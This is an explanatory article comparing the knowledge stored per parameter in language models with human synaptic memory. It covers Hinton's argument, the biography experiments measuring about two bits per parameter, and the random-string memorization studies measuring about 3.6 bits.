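# Knowledge stored per parameter in language models compared with human memory

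## The argument that chatbots know more with fewer connections

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, stores its knowledge in a long list of numbers called parameters. People store their knowledge largely in synapses, the connections between nerve cells in the brain. Researchers can count both, at least roughly, so they can ask how much knowledge a model or a brain stores for its size. Geoffrey Hinton brought this question to a wide audience. He is a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and his work on neural networks helped make today's models possible.

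In October 2023 Hinton appeared on the American television program *60 Minutes*. The biggest chatbots, he said, had only about a trillion connections, and the human brain about 100 trillion. Yet a chatbot "knows far more than you do in your hundred trillion connections", as the transcript in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023) has it. To Hinton this suggested that the chatbot has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". Written out in steps, the argument runs:

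1. A large language model has far fewer connections than a human brain, about one for every hundred.
2. The model knows more facts than any one person does.
3. A model's parameter and a brain's synapse are comparable units of storage.
4. So the model's way of getting knowledge into its connections is better than the brain's.

Hinton did not state premise 3 on the program, but his argument depends on it. We can compare storage by counting connections only if a connection in one system can do roughly the same job as a connection in the other. A building with a hundred rooms may hold less furniture than a building with one room, if the hundred rooms are much smaller.

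Hinton had come closer to saying so five months earlier, in an interview for PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the "Existential Threat" of AI* (2023). He described the trillion connections as a hundredth of the brain's "storage capacity", and said that ChatGPT nonetheless had thousands of times more basic common-sense knowledge than any human. At the end of 2024, in Valence's *AI Unpacked with Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton*, he counted synapses as "adaptable parameters", of which people have many more than the models do. He found it "very strange" that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, still knew so much more than people.

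Hinton's estimate of the gap varied. Hamilton (2023), in *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter*, reported an interview from the start of May 2023 in which Hinton said the models had between 500 billion and a trillion connections and "hundreds of times" a person's knowledge. Within days he was saying thousands of times, and he did so again in a lecture at Oxford in February 2024, according to the University of Oxford's *We Might Be Doomed, But It's Not a New Idea*. The choice of multiple affects how strong the conclusion is. If a model knows a thousand times as much as a person with a hundredth of the connections, each connection holds 100,000 times as much knowledge as a synapse. If it knows two hundred times as much, the figure drops to 20,000. Hinton did not explain in these interviews how he had counted.

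Hinton's claim was about breadth of knowledge, though, not intelligence in general. He called GPT-4 a "not very good expert at everything", meaning that someone could ask it an obscure question about British tax law, or how to solve some equation, and get a better answer than 99% of the population could give. That comparison doesn't establish whether the model knows more tax law than a tax lawyer. In May 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted Hinton as still rating GPT-4's reasoning below a person's, while putting its general knowledge ahead "by a long way".

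The conclusion is ambiguous, because "a better way of getting knowledge into connections" could mean at least two things. One is a better learning procedure, a rule for adjusting connections that packs more knowledge into each of them. The other is a way to share knowledge between copies of a model. A company can run thousands of identical copies, let each read different text, and then average the changes that each copy would make to its connections, so that every copy gains what any one of them learned. Hinton compared this to a thousand people who each take a different course and all end up knowing the content of every course. People can pass knowledge on only through sentences, which he estimated at hundreds of bits a second, compared with trillions for the models.

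Hinton also varied in how much of chatbots' advantage he attributed to copying. In the abstract of his MIT talk *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) presented copying as the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person, and named the learning procedure as a further advantage. The abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* gives copying as only "one reason". By February 2026, he was saying on a podcast that brains and models solve "slightly different problems", since people have connections to spare and little experience to fill them with (The Singju Post, 2026). He still held that the models' learning procedure is very good at packing huge amounts of knowledge into few connections.

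### Parameters and synapses

A neuron is a nerve cell that sends signals to other cells. Neurons connect at synapses, where one neuron's signal makes the next neuron more or less likely to send a signal, and the strength of that effect can change with learning. Hamilton gives the usual round numbers for the brain, 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, or an average of nearly 1,200 per neuron.

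An artificial neural network copies this arrangement in arithmetic. Each artificial neuron holds a number, and each connection multiplies that number by a weight before passing the result on. The weights are parameters: numbers that training adjusts. (Networks have a few parameters of other kinds, but the weights make up nearly all of them.)

Hinton likes to explain this with a neuron that detects an edge in a picture, an example he went through with Yascha Mounk in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*. The neuron takes input from two columns of three pixels, one on the left and one on the right. The three left-hand connections each have a weight of +1, and the three right-hand ones each have a weight of −1. If all six pixels have a brightness of 0.5, the positive and negative inputs cancel to zero and the neuron stays off. If the left-hand pixels are at 0.9 and the right-hand ones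 at 0.1, the total is 2.7 − 0.3 = 2.4, and the neuron turns on. This network has six parameters, and all its knowledge about edges is stored in their values. If the plus and minus signs are swapped, it detects the opposite edge, dark on the left and bright on the right.

A language model does the same kind of arithmetic with text, on a far larger scale. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word such as "fish" is usually one token, while a rare surname may be split into several. The model turns each token into numbers, passes them through many layers of weighted connections, and produces a probability for every token that could come next.

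### How training sets the parameters

A language model learns facts from text, without anyone entering them by hand. Robert Wright's book *The God Test*, excerpted in Fortune (2026), points out that the models begin with nothing like a dictionary and never receive one. Their parameters start as random numbers. Training has the model predict the next token in a stretch of text, then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Because the text already contains the correct answers, nobody has to label the examples, so there can be trillions of them.

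An untrained model that has read "Marie Curie was born in" might give "Warsaw" a one in 50,000 chance of coming next, no better than any other token. A crude way to improve the model would be to raise one parameter slightly, keep the change if predictions get better or reverse it if they don't, and then move on to the next parameter. Each change would be tested on a few hundred examples, so that one which helps with this sentence doesn't spoil others. Hinton estimates that this would eventually work, after billions of years.

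Backpropagation gets the same information for every parameter at once. It uses calculus to carry the gap between the model's prediction and the right answer backward through the layers, working out whether a small increase in each parameter would improve or worsen the prediction. All the parameters then shift slightly, and training continues on more text. In Hinton's example of a network that recognizes birds, a step is meant to move an answer from 55% to something like 55.001%.

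The method is old. Several people invented it independently, and Hinton's early next-word model from 1985 had about 1,000 weights and 100 training examples, according to R&D World. A trillion-parameter model is a billion times larger.

Each appearance of the fact about Curie in the training text, in any wording, counts as one exposure. After enough exposures, the model completes the sentence correctly. It stores the fact as slight changes to a great many numbers, called weights, rather than as a sentence. Those weights also serve other facts, grammar and everything else the model can do. Hinton told Valence that the weights are "where all the knowledge is".

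### Measuring knowledge in bits

A phrase like "thousands of times more" needs a unit. The natural one is the bit, which is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Suppose someone was born in one of 256 equally likely cities. A yes-or-no question can halve the list to 128, and eight such questions leave only one city, so specifying the birthplace takes 8 bits. In general, a choice among N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits.

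Partial knowledge counts too. Someone who can narrow the 256 cities down to 16, perhaps by knowing the country, has 4 of the 8 bits.

In most real choices, the possible answers aren't equally likely, so the amount of information depends on which one is correct. An answer with probability p carries −log₂ p bits. If a model gives "chips" a 90% chance of following "fish and", then finding "chips" there carries only about 0.15 bits. If the next word is instead "mushrooms", and the model gave it a one-in-a-thousand chance, it carries about 10 bits. A less likely answer rules out more of the probability the model had assigned to other answers, and a system has to store more information to get it right next time.

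Facts take up storage in a way that general patterns mostly don't. Once a model has learned how English works, it can predict a great deal of ordinary text while storing almost nothing more. It can't work out a stranger's birthday from what it already knows, so it has to store the date separately. Factual knowledge in this sense consists of associations that no other knowledge implies, such as the link between a person, the attribute "birth date" and a particular day. If a model already stores that date, the person's age in the year 2000 adds no bits, because it follows by subtraction.

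Hinton told Mounk that the models squeeze "trillions of bits of knowledge into only a trillion connections", which implies at least two bits per connection. In controlled experiments, language models stored about two bits per parameter.

### Storage capacity and stored content

Storage capacity is the most a system could hold, and stored content is what it holds now, which may be far less. An address book with 1,000 lines, each with room for one of the 256 cities, has a capacity of 8,000 bits. If the owner has filled in ten lines, its content is 80 bits. Counting the lines would not reveal the content, nor would asking the owner where people live reveal the capacity.

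Hinton's argument uses both capacity and content. In premises 1 and 3, which concern capacity, he treats connections as room for knowledge and says that the brain has a hundred times more of it. Premise 2 concerns content, because it is based on the questions that a model and a person can answer. His conclusion is about how much knowledge each system's way of learning gets into the room available.

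If a person does hold far fewer bits of fact per synapse than a model holds per parameter, it might be because synapses have a lower capacity, because much of their capacity is unused, or because they store information that general-knowledge tests don't cover. Hinton mentioned to Valence that many synapses serve other purposes, such as breathing, though he added that most synapses are in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. A general-knowledge test would give the same result in all three cases, so it can't show that synapses have a lower capacity than parameters.

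Computers commonly store each parameter as 16 binary digits, or bits, so a trillion parameters can hold at most 16 trillion bits, but that limit doesn't show how much of the space training can use. Before training, a model has all its parameters, set at random, but stores no knowledge. To measure how much it can hold, experimenters have to train it on more and more facts until the amount it stores stops growing.

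## Measuring facts in bits, and the result of two bits per parameter

A general-knowledge test is a poor way to measure how many bits a model has stored. On one such test, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model scored 63.6% and the 7-billion-parameter version scored 48.9%. The larger model's score is 1.3 times the smaller one's, but it may not hold 1.3 times as many facts, because the test samples only a few facts out of a vast number, nobody knows how often each one appeared in training, and the training text may have contained some of the questions.

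In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu of Meta and Yuanzhi Li of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI used those two scores to illustrate the problem. They avoided it by writing biographies of fictional people and training models on nothing else. They knew exactly how much information the biographies contained, so they could work out how much of it each model had learned.

### Inventing the people

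Each person gets a three-part name, such as Anya Briar Forger, picked at random from 160 million possible names (400 × 400 × 1,000). A program then picks the person's attributes, each from its own list:

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
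| Total | 212 trillion combinations | 47.59 |

The program picks every attribute independently, so a person who majored in Communications is no more likely than anyone else to work for Meta. Because the attributes are independent, their bits can be added, which gives about 47.6 bits per person. The biographies also mention the city where the person works, but this adds no bits because it is always the city of the employer's headquarters and can be worked out from the employer.

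Next the program turns the attributes into English. It has about 50 sentence templates for each attribute, so Forger "was born on" October 2, 1996 in one biography and "came into this world on" that date in another. It picks six templates, one for each of the five facts and one for the work city, and shuffles the sentences. This allows more than 11 trillion different biographies of the same person. A model trained on 1,000 of them gets 1,000 exposures to each fact, almost certainly without seeing the same text twice.

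Allen-Zhu and Li ran most of the experiments on the design of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, with two small modern changes. They trained each model in the ordinary way, starting from random parameters. The models ranged from 1 million to 500 million parameters, and the populations ranged from 10,000 to 10 million people.

### Turning prediction errors into bits

The researchers can give a trained model the words "Anya Briar Forger was born on" and look at the probability it assigns to the correct date. A model that has stored nothing about Forger can do no better than 1 in 67,200, which leaves it 16 bits short of the answer. If it gives the correct date a probability of one half, it is 1 bit short, and the researchers credit it with the other 15. If it gives the correct date a probability of 1, it gets all 16. A model that puts nearly all its probability on a wrong date can get a negative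 score.

A model's loss on an answer is the number of bits it would still need to be certain of that answer. When an answer takes several tokens, their losses add up. A model might give "October" a probability of 1/2, then "2" a probability of 1/4, and then be certain of "1996". The whole date has a probability of 1/8, and the loss is 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 bits. The total doesn't depend on how the model's vocabulary splits up the date.

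Developers usually report a model's average loss over all the tokens in a text, which would be misleading here because the average depends on how wordy the text is. A model might write the biographies fluently without having learned where anyone studied. Its loss on each university would then be 8.2 bits higher than if it had learned the answer. That adds 0.41 bits to the average loss per token in a 20-token sentence, but only 0.21 bits in a 40-token sentence. The average also includes loss that has nothing to do with the person, because no model can predict which of the 50 templates the program will pick next. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore added up the loss only on the tokens that make up names and attribute values.

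This gives the capacity ratio, here with the losses in bits:

capacity ratio = N × [(log₂ N₀ − name loss) + (log₂ S₀ − attribute loss)] ÷ P

N is the number of people and P is the number of parameters. N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), and S₀ is the number of possible attribute combinations (212 trillion). Both losses are averages per person.

The S₀ term measures the information the model stores about people, given their names. It starts from the full 47.6 bits and subtracts for what the model still gets wrong.

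The term with N₀ measures what the model knows about which people exist. The researchers calculate it from the probability the model gives each name at the start of a new biography. A model that knows nothing about the population gives each possible name a probability of 1 in 160 million, a loss of 27.3 bits. Even a perfect model has some loss, because the next biography could be about anyone in the population. With 10 million people, it can at best give each a probability of 1 in 10 million, a loss of 23.3 bits. The difference is 4 bits per person. With 10,000 people, the difference is 14 bits per person, because their names make up a much smaller share of the possible names.

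A model that has learned everything about 10 million people therefore holds 47.6 + 4 = 51.6 bits for each of them, or 516 million bits in total. At two bits per parameter, that would take 258 million parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li ran almost exactly this experiment, training a 20-layer model on facts about 10 million people. By the standard formula for its design, the model has about 255 million parameters. Training took eight and a half days on 64 Nvidia A100 chips.

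How Allen-Zhu and Li counted parameters affects the result, particularly for small models. GPT-2 has a row of parameters for each of the about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, but the biographies use only 3,275 of those tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li left out the unused rows, which reduces the smallest standard version of GPT-2 from 124 million parameters to 88 million. Including them would have lowered a result of 2 bits per parameter for that model to 1.4. Leaving them out seems fair, since those rows had no part in storing the biographies.

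### Why the facts have to be random

The formula gives the minimum information the parameters could hold, given how well the model predicts. This minimum comes from counting. If an address book records which of 256 cities each of ten friends lives in, there are 256¹⁰, or 2⁸⁰, possible books. A model whose parameters have only 79 binary digits in total has at most 2⁷⁹ different settings, so at least half of the possible books have no setting to represent them. The model needs at least 80 digits to be able to store whichever book it is given.

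*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives the general version of this counting argument. A model with W parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bW) settings, so bW must be at least the number of facts times log₂ of the number of possible values. Allen-Zhu and Li proved a harder version, which also covers models that make mistakes and must learn the names as well as the values.

The argument works only if the address book could have been any of the 2⁸⁰ possible ones. If a programmer knew in advance which one, they could write the ten cities into the model's code, and the model would answer perfectly with no trained parameters. Picking the facts at random, independently of the model's design, rules this out.

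Random facts also stop a model from getting answers right by guessing. Real facts follow patterns, which a model can use to answer questions about things it has never read. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, trained models on a table of real companies and found that they could predict some of the facts left out of training. They also found that models learned two related attributes of a company, such as its type and the code for that type, more easily together than separately. Counting every correct answer about these companies as a stored fact would overestimate how much the model had stored.

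The counting argument would still allow 16 bits in a parameter of 16 binary digits. The limit of two came from the experiments.

### The base results

The researchers find a model's limit by comparing models of different sizes trained on the same population. One million people carry about 55 million bits. A model with 100 million parameters can learn all of that, but its capacity ratio is only 0.55 because the data contains nothing more to learn. Smaller models have higher ratios until they become too small to learn everything. The highest ratio across all sizes, called the peak, is the best estimate of capacity.

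With 1,000 exposures to each fact, the peak was consistently at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model got above 2.3. Allen-Zhu and Li also found near-perfect recall in every model whose data required at most 1.8 bits per parameter, which makes it less likely that the peak came from one lucky run. For the million people, about 31 million parameters were therefore enough to learn nearly everything. A model with 10 million parameters could learn at most 23 million of the 55 million bits, or about two-fifths.

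Models with a few layers and many neurons in each reached the same peak as models with many narrow layers, though models with only one layer did slightly worse. To save computing, Allen-Zhu and Li trained only one size of model for each population of two million or more, and chose a size close to the limit. The results for the largest models therefore confirm that a ratio of about 2 is possible at that scale, but they don't show how storage levels off as models get smaller.

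The two researchers also checked whether the result was peculiar to their biographies. In one variation, the model read a single biography of each person 1,000 times. In another, Llama 2 wrote 40 versions of each person's life in more natural prose, and the model read each version 25 times. The peaks were slightly lower but still about 2 bits per parameter. With the repeated biographies, the model probably used some of its capacity to memorize the exact sentences. Llama 2's versions contained irrelevant details, usually different in each one, which also took up capacity.

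For a third set of tests they dropped the realistic attributes and gave people numbered "IDs" made of random strings. They could then vary one thing at a time:

- the number of attributes per person, from 1 to 50
- the number of pieces in each value, from 1 to 50
- the length of each piece, from 1 to 50 tokens
- the number of different pieces to choose from, from 10 to 10,000
- the size of the vocabulary, from 20 to 40,000 tokens

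The peak was at least 2 bits per parameter throughout. The formula here needs an extra term for learning which strings can occur. The biography formula omits this term, in effect treating the list of 300 universities as given. The omission makes little difference with millions of people, because the model learns the list only once.

These results support a rule for how many bits a model can store, so the number of facts that fit depends on the size of each fact. A pronoun takes 1 bit and a birth date takes 16, so a model with room for a million birth dates has room for 16 million pronouns. The two-bit figure also depends on thorough training. With 100 exposures to each fact instead of 1,000, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

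Allen-Zhu and Li wrote that models "can and only can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter". Their experiments are good evidence that models can store that much. The upper limit is less certain, because it is based on the fact that none of the training methods they tried did much better. Another method might store more, and their mathematics doesn't rule that out.

### Reciting facts and answering questions

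A model that completes "Anya Briar Forger was born on" with the correct date may only have memorized a string of words. Someone who has learned a poem by heart can often recite it without being able to answer a question about it. Hinton's claim that chatbots know more than people was about answering questions, so recited text would not be enough to support it.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) devised a test for this in an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*. They trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 people, then on questions and answers about half of those people, such as "What is the birth date of Anya Briar Forger?" Then they asked it the same kinds of questions about the other half. The model had been trained on those people's biographies but not on any questions about them, so it had to answer from what it had stored.

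When the model had seen only one biography of each person, with the sentences always in the same order, it could recite the biographies nearly perfectly but answered just 9.7% of the questions correctly. More training or a model with 682 million parameters didn't help. With five biographies per person, each worded differently and with its sentences shuffled, the model answered 96.6% correctly.

With the fixed biographies, the model got 33% of birth dates right but did much worse on every other fact. The birth date was the fact that always came straight after the name. To see why this mattered, Allen-Zhu and Li used a simple program to predict a person's employer from the numbers inside the model as it read. The program was right about 2% of the time when it used the numbers from right after the name, but almost every time when it used those from just before the employer appeared in the text.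 The model had connected the employer to all the sentences before it, so the name alone was not enough to answer a question about the employer. When the model had read five shuffled versions of each biography, the program could predict all the attributes from the name alone.

The capacity experiments repeated the question test on models trained with varied biographies. The models could answer questions about nearly everything they could recite. Only models at the limit of their capacity did noticeably worse, with total accuracy lower by a factor of 1.2, or about a sixth fewer correct answers. So most of the two bits per parameter in these models is knowledge they can use.

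The capacity ratio alone can't show whether a model can answer questions using the facts it has stored. Models that read the same biography 1,000 times also stored nearly two bits per parameter, but they could answer almost no questions about people outside the half they had practiced on.

### Other tests of the two-bit result

The biography test has since become a standard way to compare model designs. Allen-Zhu (2025) used it this way in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, with 100 exposures per person. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), by another team, applied the test to models that run the same layers several times before producing a token. Models with 1 million to 40 million parameters learned up to 500,000 biographies, with 1,000 exposures each. They stored about two bits per parameter whether they went through their layers once or four times,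 so the extra computation didn't let the parameters hold more facts.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, got a similar figure from a different experiment. Each fact linked two things by a relation, as "capital of" links Paris and France, but the links were random. Each thing had its own token, so the model didn't have to learn spelling or grammar. The researchers looked for the smallest one-layer model that could get every fact right, and allowed up to 40,000 exposures, 40 times as many as Allen-Zhu and Li used. With 1,560 facts or more, the smallest models that succeeded held between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter. The figure was lower with fewer facts, and leveled off as the number of facts grew.

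Basareh and colleagues nonetheless dispute that the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to the number of facts. They distinguish the parameters in the embedding table, which has a row of numbers for every token, from those in the layers that process these numbers. As the number of facts rose, the number of parameters in the layers grew much more slowly.

In the largest case, the model learned 49,920 facts, which carry about 700,000 bits. Its layers had about 4,600 parameters. If the layers held all the facts, each parameter would have to hold 152 bits, far more than its 16 or 32 binary digits allow. Most of the information must therefore have been in the embedding table, which had over 300,000 parameters and gained a row for every new thing the facts were about. Across the layers and the table together, the model held 2.18 bits per parameter.

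Another test by Basareh and colleagues suggests that the two-bit figure changes little when most of a model's parameters are in its layers instead of its embedding table. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but spread them over only 96 things, with 96 kinds of relation between them. The smallest successful model now had only about a quarter of its parameters in the table, and their measurements work out at about 1.8 bits per parameter.

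*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure than two bits. They trained models on random sequences of tokens instead of facts in sentences, and got 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter.

### Could seven billion parameters hold Wikipedia?

Allen-Zhu and Li calculated that a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of today's chatbots, could hold 14 billion bits at two bits per parameter. They estimate that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. The claim appeared in the abstract of their 2024 paper. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025), the shorter version for the ICLR conference, omits it from the abstract but keeps it as a remark in the text, with the words "by our estimation".

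The estimate combines a measurement with several assumptions. The experiments measured two bits per parameter in models with up to about half a billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model is 14 times larger. The ratio held steady as model size grew 500-fold, so extrapolating by another factor of 14 is reasonable, though the experiments didn't test it. Applying the ratio to the trillion connections that Hinton attributed to the largest chatbots would require extrapolating by a factor of 2,000.

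English Wikipedia had 4.5 billion words in early 2024, but the figure for textbooks is a guess. Allen-Zhu and Li looked at the online catalogs of three large publishers and judged that 100,000 books would cover everything without too much overlap. At 160,000 words per book, that makes 16 billion words, and 20.5 billion with Wikipedia included.

They had no measurement for the last step, converting words to bits. They wrote only that "we believe they contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge", which is less than 0.7 bits per word.

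The paper's own biographies can be used to roughly check its estimate of 14 billion bits for Wikipedia and textbooks. The sample biography of Anya Briar Forger has 54 words and, in a population of 10 million, carries about 52 bits, or a little under one bit per word. At that density, Wikipedia and textbooks would contain nearly 20 billion bits, and a model would need about 10 billion parameters to hold them. Most prose should be less dense than a list of random facts about a stranger because it explains and repeats things, but tables of dates and populations could be much denser. The true figure could easily be two or three times the paper's, but 14 billion bits is plausible as a rough estimate.

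Lu and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters to memorize all of Wikidata, a public database of facts connected to Wikipedia, with 100 exposures to each fact. They extrapolated this from small models trained on samples of the database. Wikidata has about 15 billion entries by their count, so the model would need about 67 parameters per fact, far more than the 5 or so per attribute in the example with 10 million invented people.

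Part of the difference probably comes from training, since Lu and colleagues assumed a tenth as many exposures, and their results show that capacity keeps rising until about 1,000. Basareh and colleagues also think they did too little to tune the training for each size of model. Even with better training, though, a model with 7 billion parameters couldn't store Wikidata. It would have less than one bit for each entry, which is too little to store the answer to a random yes-or-no question. Wikidata includes many things that have no article in English Wikipedia, so the two estimates don't contradict each other. But a model that could hold an encyclopedia and a library of textbooks would still be far too small for everything on public record.

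The estimate of 14 billion bits also holds only if a model uses all its parameters for facts. The models in the biography experiments had little to learn besides facts and about 300 sentence templates. A released model also has to store grammar, several languages, computer code and much more. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that this other knowledge leaves orders of magnitude less room for random facts than the parameter count suggests. That argument is theoretical, is not based on measurements of a released model, and may overstate the loss. Still, 14 billion bits is best read as what 7 billion parameters could hold if they stored only facts and training repeated each one about 1,000 times.

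## Memorizing random text, and the result of 3.6 bits per parameter

The biography experiments score a model only on names and attribute values. If the model also remembers that Anya Briar Forger's employer came up in the third sentence, that memory takes up room in its parameters but doesn't count toward the score. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues tried to measure everything a model keeps about its training data, factual or not, and arrived at about 3.6 bits per parameter, nearly twice the figure for facts.

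A year later the paper appeared as a talk at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, under the slightly different title *How much can language models memorize?* The abstract still gives about 3.6 bits per parameter, and ICML (2026) listed the paper among the honorable mentions for its outstanding paper award.

The two figures differ by less than a factor of two, which is much smaller than the hundredfold gap in the number of connections that Hinton described. But the reasons for the difference matter when multiplying a parameter count by a number of bits, because they affect which bits to count.

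### Memorization as compression

Suppose two computers hold copies of the same language model, and one wants to send the other a sentence. It can save space by sending only what the model fails to predict. With a standard technique called arithmetic coding, the message takes almost exactly as many bits as the model's loss on the sentence, so a sentence that the model has learned by heart shrinks to almost nothing. Morris and colleagues define memorization as the saving:

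memorized bits = bits to encode the data without the trained model − bits to encode it with the model

With ordinary text, part of the saving comes from general knowledge of the language rather than memory of that particular text. A sentence might take 200 bits to send with no knowledge of English, 120 with a model that knows English well but has never seen the sentence, and 90 with the model under study, which trained on it. The first 80 bits saved are what the researchers call generalization. The other 30 are unintended memorization, the information that the model holds about its own training data beyond the general patterns.

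Separating memorization from general knowledge requires knowing what a model with only general knowledge would have predicted. For English nobody knows this exactly, so researchers have to estimate it with a second language model. If the estimate is poor, some general knowledge will be counted as memorization.

### Filling a model with random tokens

Morris and colleagues avoided the problem by training models on text with no patterns. Each training example was a string of 64 tokens, each picked at random from 2,048 equally likely ones. One token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a string carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits.

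No string gives any information about another, and the start of a string gives none about the rest. The best possible prediction for a new string therefore gives each token a probability of 1 in 2,048, which leaves the encoding at 704 bits. If a trained model can encode one of its training strings in 64 bits, it must have stored 640 bits about that string, because it could not have inferred them from other text.

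Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the method and checked this directly by scoring their trained models on 1,024 random strings absent from the training data. The average saving stayed below a quarter of a bit per string.

The rest of the procedure resembles the search for a peak in the biography experiments. The researchers train a model of a given size on a small set of strings, then train new models of the same size on larger and larger sets. At first the total number of memorized bits grows in proportion to the data, because the model learns nearly every string. Then the total levels off. Since the strings contain no general patterns to learn instead, this plateau is the most that a model of that size can hold when trained this way.

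One of their models had 6.86 million parameters and leveled off at 25.1 million bits:

25.1 million bits ÷ 6.86 million parameters ≈ 3.66 bits per parameter

That equals the information in about 35,700 complete strings, so the model used about three parameters for each random token. If its training set had contained twice that many strings, it would still have stored about 25 million bits, or half of each string on average.

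Morris and colleagues trained each model for a million steps to get close to the limit, and they warn that other designs and training methods may give different figures.

### Twice the digits for a tenth more storage

Computers can store a parameter with 32 binary digits instead of the usual 16, which records its value much more precisely. Morris and colleagues trained their models both ways. The models memorized an average of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16 digits and 3.83 with 32.

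Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 binary digits per parameter increased the amount stored by about a third of a bit per parameter, or 9%. If the number of digits were the limit, the amount stored should have doubled. The models used 22% of their digits' theoretical capacity at 16 digits and 12% at 32. The size of a model's file is therefore a poor guide to how much it can hold, because a 32-digit version takes up twice the disk space but stores almost the same amount.

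A likely reason is that the last few digits of a weight hardly affect the model's output. Training adjusts millions of weights together in small, noisy steps, and a string stays stored only if the model can still reproduce it after the next few thousand steps have changed the weights. Information written in the finest digits wouldn't survive those changes. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but it shows that something other than the number of digits sets the limit. *Physics of Language Models* is consistent with this, since the two bits of factual knowledge per parameter survived when the weights were cut to 8 digits.

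### What happens with real text

The researchers then trained models on passages of ordinary web text, with duplicates removed, and measured unintended memorization against a reference model. With small training sets, the results were similar to those for random strings. The models memorized more as the data grew, until they approached the capacity estimated from random strings.

After that, the total memorized stays level for random strings but falls for real text. A model that has run out of room for individual passages can still improve its predictions by learning patterns that many passages share, such as grammar or common phrases, and the parameters it uses for these patterns can no longer store particular passages. The models' error on unseen text was highest around the point where the data outgrew their capacity, and fell as the data grew further.

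With enough data, memorization of individual passages became hard to detect. Given the first part of a passage, a model completed passages from its training set about as often as passages outside it, so the completions must have come mostly from general patterns. The researchers also fitted formulas for how well an outsider could tell whether a passage had been in the training data, and found that this got harder as the data grew relative to the model's capacity. This is because more data leaves less capacity for each token. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model trained on 1,000 tokens per parameter could store at most 0.0036 bits per token on average. It can still memorize some things that appeared often enough, but only by storing almost nothing about most of the rest.

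The 2025 abstract said that "grokking" begins at this turning point. Researchers use the word for when a model first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns the rule behind them. The ICML abstract omits the word but still claims that models memorize until they are full and then begin to generalize.

Models don't always memorize before they generalize. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small models on division in modular arithmetic, where a short rule gives every answer. Some of the models had more than enough capacity to memorize all the training examples, yet learned the rule straight away. Whether a model memorized first depended on whether it could memorize the examples faster than it could learn the rule. Web text has no single short rule, which may be why filling the model's capacity mattered more there.

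### Later measurements between 0.8 and 4 bits

Tan and colleagues came closest to independently repeating the random-string experiment. They took a 2.2-million-parameter model already trained on Wikipedia text and trained all its parameters further on random strings, at 32-bit precision. The model stored 3.95 bits per parameter, close to the 3.83 that Morris and colleagues found.

Their main subject was adapters, small sets of new parameters that developers add to a finished model while leaving its original parameters frozen. Adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter on the same small model. An adapter in the layers that process each token separately stored one and a half times as much as one of nearly the same size in the attention layers, which carry information between tokens.

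One of their tests shows that a low measurement can have a cause other than limited capacity. An adapter on a frozen model with random parameters measured at only 0.71 bits per parameter. The frozen model's outputs were too small to give any token a probability above about 2%, so even a perfectly stored string could appear only half stored. When they added a single trainable number to scale up the outputs, the same adapter reached 3.23 bits per parameter.

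Song and Ye used the approach of Morris and colleagues and got 0.785 bits per parameter. Their models were tiny, with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, and had to learn a random answer to each random sequence of four tokens. Only the answer counted, and it was worth less than 7 bits. Training also used dropout, which switched off a random fifth of the signals in part of the network on each step, and weight decay, which kept pulling every parameter toward zero. Both work against memorization and are common ways to make a model rely on general patterns. Song and Ye didn't try to find out which of these differences lowered the figure, and they present it as a yardstick for their own models. But it does show that 3.6 isn't a constant for every network of this type.

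### Why the figure for random text is higher

The best-supported explanation is the scoring method itself. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) trained GPT-2-style models on invented biographies, with 1,000 exposures to each person, and scored them in two ways. The biography formula gave about 1.7 bits per parameter for a 25-million-parameter model with 16-digit precision. The second score, adapted from the compression method, measured how much better a model predicted the biographies of people in its training data than those of people it had not seen. It gave 3.0 to 3.3 bits per parameter for models with 10 million and 25 million parameters, and 2.5 to 2.7 for models with 50 million.

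Across the 16-digit models, the second score was 1.55 to 2.13 times the first. The two headline figures, 3.6 and 2, differ by a factor of 1.8. So changing the scoring method can produce a gap this large even when the parameters, data and training are the same.

The content of the extra bits is less clear. Sentence templates and grammar help a model predict biographies it hasn't seen as much as those it was trained on, so they don't account for the extra bits. Paudel and Sheshappanavar conclude that the excess is information about individual people outside the six attributes, though they haven't traced it to particular tokens.

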